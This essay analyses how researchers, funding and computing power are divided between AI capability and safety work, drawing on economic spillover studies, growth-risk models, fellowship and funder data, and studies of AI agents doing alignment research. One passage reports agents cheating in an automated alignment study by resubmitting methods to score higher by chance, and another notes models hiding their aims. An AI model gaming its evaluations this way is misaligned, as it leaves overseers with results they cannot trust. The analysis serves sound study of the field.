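The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, a coding model that earns its developer $1 billion in profit could be worth about $45 billion to society.

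These benefits are hard to measure because one company's research can help or hurt another company. A car maker may learn from a battery company's patents, but it loses customers when a rival car maker builds a better engine. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects and used changes in tax incentives for research to identify what caused them. They found that research by American firms returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

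The gap may have grown since. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) added data up to 2015 and estimated that extra research returns 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the firm that does it, a ratio of about 4. But when they used tax credits to identify cause and effect, their estimate of how much other firms' technology raises a firm's market value fell by two thirds. The estimated effect on productivity barely changed.

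Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the economist who calculated how much to spend on AI risk.) Suppose a year of research costs a fraction c of GDP and makes the economy permanently larger by a fraction g. With a discount rate of r, each dollar of research brings benefits of

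(g/r) / c

With American growth of 1.8 percent, research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP and a discount rate of 5 percent, the average return on a dollar of research is about $13. That is probably too high, since ideas take time to spread and some growth has other causes. But Jones and Summers find it hard to get below $4 even with conservative assumptions, and counting better health or benefits abroad can raise the figure above $20. They calculate that an extra dollar of research would return between $3.70 and $11.40, depending mainly on how quickly additional researchers become less useful.

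Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could change the economy, lets users assume that AI research is worth between 2 and 20 times as much to society as to whoever pays for it, with a default of 8. When users turn this assumption on, the simulated economy invests too little in AI research.

The best reply is that none of these estimates includes a catastrophe. Jones and Summers list reasons companies might do too much research, such as taking customers from rivals or duplicating each other's work, but disaster isn't one of them. In *GATE*, a planner chooses investments to maximise the value of future consumption, and nothing in the model can end that consumption. Data on past growth can't account for a catastrophe either, because if research had killed everyone, nobody would be left to calculate its return.

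The omission could be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If the world spends $100 billion on a year of capability research and each dollar yields $4 of benefit, society gains $300 billion after costs. An added chance of about 1 in 11,000 of the disaster that kills all Americans would cancel that gain. At $20 of benefit per dollar, the break-even chance is about 1 in 1,800. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years, which is about 1 in 2,000 a year if it is spread evenly. That falls between those two break-even chances, although one year's research wouldn't be responsible for all of the risk.

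These studies also give rough values for κ, the share of the benefit that the developer keeps. The earlier calculations used an assumed value of 0.02. The table uses the same developer, which would lose $1 trillion in either disaster. The developer does too much capability work when κ/θ is above 1.

| Estimate | κ | κ/θ if all Americans die | κ/θ if one million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 0.022 | 75 | 0.2 |
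| *GATE*, default setting | 0.125 | 425 | 1.3 |
| Lucking and colleagues | 0.24 | 800 | 2.4 |

For a disaster that kills a million people, the answer depends on which estimate of the developer's share of the benefit is correct. With Nordhaus's figure, the defender is right and the developer does too little capability work. For the larger disaster, the defender would be right only if the developer kept less than 0.03 cents of each dollar of benefit, and all the estimates are far higher.

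Spillovers are also a weak reason to prefer capability work to safety work, because safety findings spill over too. The estimates mainly support more research of all kinds, with the extra researchers coming from banks or advertising companies instead of safety teams.

### Research that serves both aims

Counting researchers as either capability or safety staff may exaggerate the conflict between them. Researchers could not study how language models hide their aims until some models were able to do so. Progress in capabilities can also make systems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, which makes models more robust and easier to monitor as well as more accurate. A model that better understands the world can do harder tasks and is less likely to cause accidental damage.

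If much capability work has such effects, the published counts understate how much effort goes into safety. But safety work can also raise capabilities, and that would make the counts overstate it. Training on human feedback improves both safety and capabilities. So does work on truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration (being confident only when right) and honesty. Because a more accurate model is a more capable one, they recommend that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty.

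Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains "capabilities externalities" and suggest that researchers report them alongside any improvement in safety. For example, suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with an extra point on a test of spotting unusual inputs. A new method that adds five points to both makes the classifier only as safe as others of that accuracy, while one that adds five points on unusual inputs and none on accuracy has clearly made it safer. In the real data they present, detection usually rises with accuracy, but some methods improve detection alone.

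In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of language models. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, so a company could train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. The researchers called this "safetywashing". The study is now old for such a fast-changing field. It also doesn't show that the improvements were worthless, since users benefit if larger models really do give fewer false answers. But the developer would have built the larger model anyway, so those gains are no reason to think the developer needs fewer safety researchers.

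A better safety score also doesn't guarantee less harm, because people may use a safer product more. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses and people use it a million times, it makes 1,000 such mistakes. If new research halves the error rate but also makes the model so useful that people use it three million times, the number of mistakes rises to 1,500. The benefits may have tripled too, so the change could still be worthwhile, but not if the mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

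Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to have something to study. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build better models to study. This reply was open to doubt in 2022, when models could do much less, but it is stronger now that developers release new models every few months.

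### Getting through a dangerous period faster

The most surprising defence of capability work is that faster progress could make extinction less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of surviving is

e^(−X)

where X is the yearly risk added up over all future years. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a risk of 1 percent a year, after which the danger disappears. If the stage lasts 50 years, X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 percent. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, since the danger would continue until it killed everyone.

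This works only if the danger eventually fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people had mostly asserted that it would, without defending the claim. They argue that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when consumption doubles, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does.

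In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is modest because the jump removes only ten years of a small risk.

Advanced AI may not fit this picture, because much of the danger could come from building new systems instead of living with existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this case too. If society doesn't adjust its precautions, multiplying the speed of progress by m multiplies X by

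m^(ζ − 1)

Here ζ measures how strongly the yearly risk responds to speed. If ζ is 1, each new technology is like a turn of Russian roulette, and taking the turns faster doesn't change X. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises X by 41 percent. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI, since a developer that releases models twice as fast has less time to learn from each one.

Good policy makes speed look safer in the model. Once society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

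ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

β measures how strongly precautions reduce the risk, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values from the simulation, 2 and 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. This is because faster progress leads the planner to take more precautions, and in the model one set of precautions covers every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Testing AI models resembles the equipment more closely, because evaluators have to test each new model.

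Their argument also applies only when all technologies speed up together, including those that protect people. They give a counterexample in which the danger is A × x, where A is technology and x falls over time as safety improves:

A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If k is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If k is 1.5, technology advances faster while safety improves at the same pace as before. The risk then falls so slowly that X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

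Moving a researcher from safety to capability work is even less balanced than this, because it speeds up A and slows the improvement in x. The acceleration argument may therefore be a good reason to welcome economic growth, but it gives little support to the current division of researchers. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the argument, one participant suggests giving safety a larger share of resources without slowing growth, and doubts that hurrying helps if the most dangerous period, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, is still ahead and the peak risk is very high.

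Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results for the case with safety policy also assume that whoever sets the policy, such as a government, weighs consumption against safety correctly. They say that slowing technology could lower the total risk if policy failed badly for long enough. A developer that bears 0.03 percent of the loss from a disaster doesn't weigh the two correctly, so without strong regulation this assumption probably fails for AI.

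The later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and could easily be high. A passage from it, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that if the risk from new experiments rises more than in proportion to their pace, faster growth makes them more dangerous, which can limit how high the safest rate is. Whether AI should speed up or slow down then depends on whether it is now below or above that rate.

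Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would end them. Getting that AI ten years sooner would avoid a risk of about 1 percent. If rushing raised the chance of the AI itself causing a catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point, waiting would be safer.

### Whether the gap is closing

Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent in five years, by Silva's count. This could be a healthy response, with researchers moving to safety when it became useful. In 2015, the best systems labelled photographs and played video games, so there were few dangerous abilities to study.

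Waiting has a downside, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that people make about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They compare AI to the internet, whose designers paid little attention to security at first, leaving everyone with security problems ever since.

Relabelling explains some of the growth but can't easily explain all of it, because more than nine tenths of the safety papers in 2025 would have to be relabelled work. If half were, the share would still have risen from 0.5 to 3.2 percent. Some of the remaining papers may improve capabilities as much as safety, which a count based on titles and abstracts would often not show.

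Even a real increase in safety research might be too slow. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 while safety's share rises from 5 to 8 percent. The number of safety researchers more than triples, from 50 to 160, but the number of other researchers also rises, from 950 to 1,840. If safety researchers often duplicate each other's work, the rate of safety progress might grow only with the square root of their number. It would then be just 1.8 times as fast.

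Whether a small group of safety researchers is enough depends on how well their methods carry over from one model to the next. A good way to filter dangerous biology out of training data can work for many generations of models, so a small group could accumulate useful methods. If each new model makes the old methods unreliable, safety researchers have to start again while capability researchers keep building on their earlier work.

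AI systems that do research could shift the balance between capability and safety work even if no researcher switched fields. Suppose they make capability researchers five times as productive and safety researchers only twice as productive, because success is easier to check in capability work. A company with 8 percent of its researchers in safety would then get only about 3 percent of its research output from them. If AI instead helped safety researchers more, their share of the output would exceed 8 percent.

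### How many researchers should do each kind of work

An equal split between capability and safety researchers would probably be wasteful. The split is efficient when the last researcher in each kind of work adds the same value, because society would then gain nothing by moving another person from one to the other.

For example, suppose that C capability researchers and S safety researchers are together worth

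$9 billion × ln C + $1 billion × ln S

The logarithms mean that doubling either group adds a fixed amount, so each new person adds less than the one before. Another capability researcher adds about $9 billion/C, and another safety researcher about $1 billion/S. With 1,000 researchers, the best division is 900 to 100, where one more researcher in either group would add about $10 million. With 500 in each group, another capability researcher would add $18 million and another safety researcher only $2 million.

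A nine-to-one split can therefore be exactly right, and so can spending nothing on safety for a while. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the best policy includes no safety spending until about 25 years from now, even though the risk is rising. They consider this a potentially unappealing feature of the model and attribute it to the assumption that the first dollars of safety spending don't reduce the risk enormously. If those dollars did, the best policy would include some spending from the start.

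But companies have no reason to equalise the value that each kind of researcher adds for society. They compare what each adds to their own profits. In the example, a developer that keeps a share κ of the benefits of capability work and a share θ of those of safety work would choose

S/C = (θ/κ) × the best S/C for society

If such a developer has one safety researcher for every nine capability researchers, the formula gives the share of researchers who should have been in safety:

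| κ/θ | Case from the earlier examples | Best share in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A disaster kills a million Americans and ruins the company | 2% |
| 1 | The company keeps equal shares of the benefits and losses | 10% |
| 2 | The same million deaths, but the company loses only a tenth of its value | 18% |
| 68 | A disaster kills all Americans | 88% |

The 88 percent figure is based on the assumptions that the company hired its present safety staff to prevent that disaster and did so only for profit, so it isn't a recommendation. Many of them probably work on ordinary product failures, and some have jobs because managers care about people outside the company. Still, the same staff numbers could mean there are far too many safety researchers or far too few.

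A better guide to where researchers should work is how much one more person could achieve there. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest considering how much risk a problem involves, how few people work on it and how much progress researchers could make on it. They consider capabilities research obviously not neglected. But a neglected safety problem can still be a poor choice if nobody knows how to make progress on it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that moving many researchers to safety would help.

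They also argue that the returns to reducing existential risk don't fall steeply. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, humanity lasts 100 years on average. Cutting the risk to 0.1 percent extends that to 1,000 years, and cutting it again to 0.01 percent extends it to 10,000. The second cut adds ten times as many years as the first, so it is worth ten times as much to someone who values every future year equally. Someone who cares only about surviving the next year would value it a tenth as much as the first, because it lowers that year's risk by 0.09 percentage points rather than 0.9.

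## Whether more money would move researchers into safety work

More money would increase the number of safety researchers only if funding is what limits their number. Safety organisations might instead be short of people who want the work and can do it, or of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers.

The number of newcomers the field can take on is the smallest of three numbers:

N = min(P, W, k × M)

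The number of newcomers that organisations can hire is limited by the number of paid posts, the number of willing and able applicants, or the number of people supervisors can take on, whichever is smallest. Suppose there are 300 posts, 1,000 good applicants, and 40 supervisors who can each take four people. Organisations can then hire 160. Paying for 100 more junior posts would add nobody, while finding ten more supervisors would add 40 researchers. If there were 100 supervisors instead, posts would be the limit, and paying for 100 more would add 100 researchers.

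The pay explanation of the gap predicts that safety work will run out of posts before it runs out of willing people, while the credit and belief explanations predict that willing people will run out first.

### Long queues for fellowships

Many people enter the field through fellowships, spending a few months on a research project under a mentor. About 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) gives somewhat higher estimates for most programmes, with 3 to 10 percent accepted at selective full-time ones and about 20 percent at part-time remote ones. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6 percent.

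There are probably far fewer new jobs than fellows. The 2025 headcount was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 three years earlier, or growth of 40 percent a year. Another year at that rate would create 440 jobs, about one for every five fellows. The true number of jobs per fellow is probably higher, because the headcount misses many university researchers and some people complete more than one fellowship.

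If safety employers were short of applicants, they would hire most of the suitable ones. A large number of unsuccessful applicants therefore suggests that there are too few jobs, unless most of those applicants can't do the work. The lack of a pay premium for safety jobs also suggests that there are too few of them.

Acceptance rates also overstate the competition for places when people apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each apply to five programmes that have 2,000 places between them, the programmes receive 50,000 applications and accept 4 percent of them, but up to 20 percent of the people get a place.

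The fellowship programme MATS reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. It scored their applications with a language model and passed 804 applicants on to mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS could apparently have grown by half by taking only people its mentors had ranked. Even more people may have been suitable, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten candidates. MATS had earlier cut 1,187 people to leave a number that mentors had time to review, and many of those it cut may have been good enough.

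Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that they have too few suitable applicants, though they may instead be unable to tell who is suitable.

A queue of applicants for safety jobs doesn't refute the belief account either. If only 5 percent of 50,000 machine learning researchers wanted safety jobs, 2,500 people would compete for those 440 posts. Beliefs could then explain why the other 95 percent work on something else, but adding posts would still bring in more safety researchers until no applicants were left.

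### A shortage of supervisors

MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. Even well-funded organisations have to limit their hiring, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well. Many therefore hire only people who already need little supervision.

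Fellowships mostly produce junior researchers, which would help explain why safety employers reject thousands of applicants yet complain that they can't find staff. MATS Research reports that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently, so employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust.

The interviews are a summary of impressions, and the interviewees already worked in the field. Some experienced outsiders say they struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had attempted. Few of them could have supervised machine learning research immediately, but some might have managed the people doing that research.

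MATS Research found the opposite problem at a few larger organisations, which clearly had the capacity to supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. This finding fits the explanation based on pay.

Money can also buy supervision. Suppose a nonprofit hires a senior researcher from a frontier developer for $1 million a year to supervise four juniors paid $200,000 each. The team costs $1.8 million a year, or $360,000 per person, which a large donor could easily afford. But if the senior researcher comes from another safety team, the field doesn't gain a supervisor.

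Funders also disagree about whether the field is short of people or money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest donor, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes a shortage of money. Zvi struggled to find worthy applications as a grant recommender in 2021, but by 2025 many good applicants had grown too large for the fund to support.

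Both could be right about the projects they see. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who can run large organisations, and it recently approved $160 million for one led by Geoffrey Irving. Unknown applicants with small projects have more trouble finding money. In a round described in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), 581 projects competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 received grants, which averaged about $30,000. Another $1.8 million would have paid for the endorsed projects that got nothing, of which there were at least 58.

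Choosing grants also takes staff time. Only a few dozen people worldwide do this work for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Funders can save staff time by making larger grants, but these tend to go to teams that already have well-known leaders.

### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Manifund's figures for the main philanthropic funders, last updated on 1 November 2026, show a similar rise among the others. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of its numbers are guesses based on public statements.

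| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
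| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure because Manifund adds up two public lists of grants that cover slightly different work. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

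The total includes some money twice, since some of these funders give to each other. It also includes policy work and training, and it mixes money promised with money spent. For example, Coefficient Giving's recent grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year.

Governments appear to give much less in grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That total included £5.6 million from OpenAI and more from Microsoft and others. In the United States, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year.

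Governments also employ researchers directly. The UK institute opened in 2023 and had about 75 staff in the 2025 headcount, 50 of whom did technical work. A government can evidently create and fill safety posts within two years. The headcount doesn't cover where these people worked before, so some may have come from other safety organisations.

Companies pay for some outside research too. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants from the Alignment Project usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also runs a fellowship for outside safety researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

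Developers probably spend additional money on their own safety staff, which the figures above don't include. If the 373 people Glass.ai found at four developers were each paid $1 million a year, their pay would total $373 million, about two thirds of what the philanthropic funders gave in 2025.

On the same assumption, 4,000 researchers at those four companies would cost $4 billion a year, more than twice the philanthropic total for 2026. Chips would add a great deal to that. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, 44 times what these funders expect to give in 2026. The funders' total is also about a twentieth of the $34 billion a year that Jones's corrected rough calculation would justify for the United States.

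Safety funding may soon grow much more. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described a possible $40 billion a year that depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. But much of this money depends on the success of the companies whose risks it is meant to reduce.

Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the value of frontier developers fell by 80 percent within two years. Employees who planned to donate shares would have much less to give, and some older donors also have large investments in AI. One commenter suggested that safety funding would matter less then. Capability jobs would probably pay less too, so a safety organisation could hire more people with each dollar it had left.

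### How readily scientists change subject

New money can also attract people who already work on something else. The best evidence comes from medical research, where Myers studied which scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications on particular topics.

Myers used a statistical model to estimate how scientists weigh research money against a change of topic, across many funding calls and scientists. Suppose scientists are equally likely to pursue a familiar topic that offers $2 million and an unfamiliar one that offers $6 million. An extra $4 million in research money is then just enough to offset the change of direction. The American Economic Association reports that the scientists responded much more readily to calls that closely matched their current research.

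Myers estimated in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in grant money to change her research by 30 percent. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Since the $4 million is an expected amount, a scientist with a one in five chance of winning a grant would need it to be worth about $20 million.

In an earlier draft, Myers reported that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a small difference in practice. Targeted grants could still be worth their cost, because the published study found signs that they attracted more productive scientists.

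These sums don't translate directly into machine learning salaries. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so $4 million in research money is worth much less to a scientist than $4 million in pay. A biologist who changes subject may also need new equipment and years of new training. An engineer who trains models to write better code already has most of the skills needed to train them to refuse dangerous requests, so the move could be easy, though a researcher who wants to study deception may have to learn a new way of working.

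The harm to an academic's reputation from changing topics is more relevant to safety work, so Myers's results suggest that modest safety grants will mostly attract professors whose research is already close to safety.

The fuel price study by Aghion and colleagues is more encouraging, since car companies filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones when fuel prices rose. But a company can do that by hiring different engineers, so individual engineers may not have changed subject. Higher fuel prices also made clean cars more profitable, whereas a grant to a safety nonprofit doesn't make safety work more profitable for OpenAI. A charge on risk or a rule that customers care about would be a closer comparison.

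Neither study gives the number that funders most need, which is how many more safety researchers there would be if funding rose by 1 percent. If that elasticity is ε and stays constant, the number of researchers grows in proportion to

(new funding / old funding)^ε

Philanthropic funding should be about 3.3 times as high in 2026 as in 2025. Starting from 1,100 full-time equivalents, three invented values of ε give very different results:

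| ε | Safety workers after the increase | Extra funding per extra worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,400 | $4.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 | 3,600 | $0.5 million |

This attributes all the growth to philanthropy, although governments and developers employ some of these people. When ε is low, most of the new money goes into higher salaries and more chips for people who already work on safety. That isn't necessarily a waste, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both, partly so they can compete with developers for staff.

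The supply of safety researchers probably responds more to funding over ten years than over one, because students can choose a growing field before they have a career in another one to give up. American medicine shows how strong this effect can be. Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants* quotes a person who had worked in the system as saying that as the NIH's budget grew, universities added more scientists than the money could support. The success rate of grant applications fell from 60 percent in the 1950s to 10 percent in 2025.

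If safety funding keeps rising and students expect it to continue, applicants could increase faster than places, making fellowships even harder to enter even while the number of paid researchers grows quickly. To find out whether its money moves people into safety work, a funder would have to count those who moved and ask what they would have done otherwise. MATS says that 80 percent of its fellows from before 2025 now work on AI safety, but some of them would have done so without the fellowship.

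### Research by AI agents

A donor can also buy safety research without hiring a researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tested ways to train the model, and shared the results.

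Every method got about half an hour of training on one chip. On each test, its score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. This average is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by scoring very well on one test and zero on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

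The agents reduced all ten problems, and their top methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

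The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. In a fairer test, a researcher would have the same chips for the same two days. But the agents did just as well when they chose their own starting point as when they began with a human idea, which suggests they didn't need much guidance on these problems.

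An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The $960 excludes the cost of chips for training, but 150 half-hour attempts would take only 75 hours on one chip.

Agents may also be able to work on stronger models than these. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on a test of all ten problems to 65 percent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

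All of this depended on the agents having tests to check whether they had succeeded. Safety researchers also have to decide which dangers to test for and whether a good result means what it seems to mean. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

### Judging which research is worth doing

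*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good safety project from a bad one. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and scored one proposal much higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

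With so few pairs, a model's score could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, and almost none of the models clearly did better than guessing. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The researchers' disagreements with each other may matter more for funders. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77 percent when they also required a large difference in scores. If experienced people disagree this often, fellowships and donors probably reject many applicants whom another reviewer would have accepted, which weakens the argument that rejected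 applicants lack skill.

Models seem to have similar trouble outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often found the topics people went on to study, but rarely the specific methods. Expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought the models' proposals were furthest behind the human ideas in their chance of success.

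*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone, because much alignment research has no clear test of success.

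### From dividing people to dividing computing power

Cheap AI agents change which of the three numbers at the start of this section is smallest. A developer can run as many agents as it has chips for, so willing workers are no longer scarce, but supervisors become scarcer except where an automatic test can do their job.

A nonprofit with $1 million a year could hire four researchers at $250,000 each, or hire one and spend the other $750,000 on AI agents. At $4 an hour, that would keep 21 agents running all year. At the pace in Chen and colleagues' study, they would try about 117,000 methods. The researcher could read about 2 percent of them if she read ten a day for 250 days. For problems with good tests, she could read only the methods that scored best. For other problems, the nonprofit might learn more from four researchers.

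MATS Research expects a similar change in hiring. The organisations it interviewed thought they would need fewer junior staff to run experiments and more people who could choose good research directions within two to five years. Experienced engineers already get more from AI tools because they notice when the output is poor. Many of the 2,000 or more fellows who finish in 2026 may therefore be training for work that agents will soon do cheaply, although some will become the supervisors the field lacks.

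Funders already pay for computing power as well as people. According to MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, each fellow received $5,000 a month for living expenses, plus housing and meals, and $8,000 a month for computing power.

How a frontier developer divides its chips could soon matter far more than how it divides its staff. Suppose a developer has 900 capability researchers, 100 safety researchers, and AI agents that do as much work as another 9,000 people. If it gives 5 percent of the agents' computing power to safety, safety gets the equivalent of 550 of 10,000 researchers, or 5.5 percent. Moving 50 people from capability to safety work would raise that to 6 percent, while doubling safety's share of the agents' computing power would raise it to 10 percent.

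The same amount of computing power may still produce less progress on safety than on capabilities. Chen and colleagues expect harder safety failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. They warn that safety could then improve more slowly.

Academic credit and personal beliefs would have less influence on how AI agents are divided between capabilities and safety work, because an agent doesn't need a job or a reputation. Managers' beliefs would matter more, since a few people could redirect thousands of agents in an afternoon. Company demand would also matter more. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, ran short of chips even though the company had publicly promised it 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

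Donors can buy chips for researchers outside the AI developers, but they can't buy them access to unreleased models. A nonprofit with plenty of computing power could test thousands of training methods on small open models and still not know whether the best ones work on the model a developer plans to release next.

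## Hiring, publication and funding data that would test the accounts

If the pay account is right, a donor who wants more safety researchers should fund new posts, but new posts would achieve little if hardly anyone wanted them. The accounts also predict different behavior by researchers and developers.

| Account | Pay | Vacancies | Choice of topic | Response to a shock | Finding that would count against it |
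|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and company demand | Capability work pays more or has far more posts | Safety posts are few and fill quickly | Researchers change topic to suit a new employer | New safety posts attract capability researchers | Well-paid safety posts stay empty |
| Academic credit | Equal pay doesn't attract people to safety | Safety posts that allow publishing fill first | Researchers follow what reviewers and hiring committees reward | A respected new safety benchmark attracts people | Safety papers earn as much credit as others, but researchers still avoid the subject |
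| Beliefs about risk | Worried researchers accept less pay for safety work | Safety posts become hard to fill once the worried researchers have jobs | Researchers keep their topics when they change employer | Alarming events move people into safety at unchanged pay | Researchers become much more worried but don't change their work |
| Externality | Developers pay little for skills that mainly protect outsiders | Most safety posts concern failures that lose customers | Staff study customers' problems more than outsiders' | Safety hiring rises when developers must pay for harm | A large rise in liability leaves safety work unchanged |
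| Self-correction | Safety pay rises as models become more dangerous | Safety posts grow faster than capability posts | Researchers move to safety as its problems become easier to study | Safety hiring rises after incidents and stays higher | Serious incidents bring no lasting increase |

Some of these predictions overlap. If there are 100 safety jobs and 2,000 worried researchers, the jobs will fill quickly even if all other researchers avoid safety because they doubt the danger. Changes are therefore more informative than levels, especially the changes seen as employers keep adding jobs until applicants run short.

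### Pay for researchers with similar records

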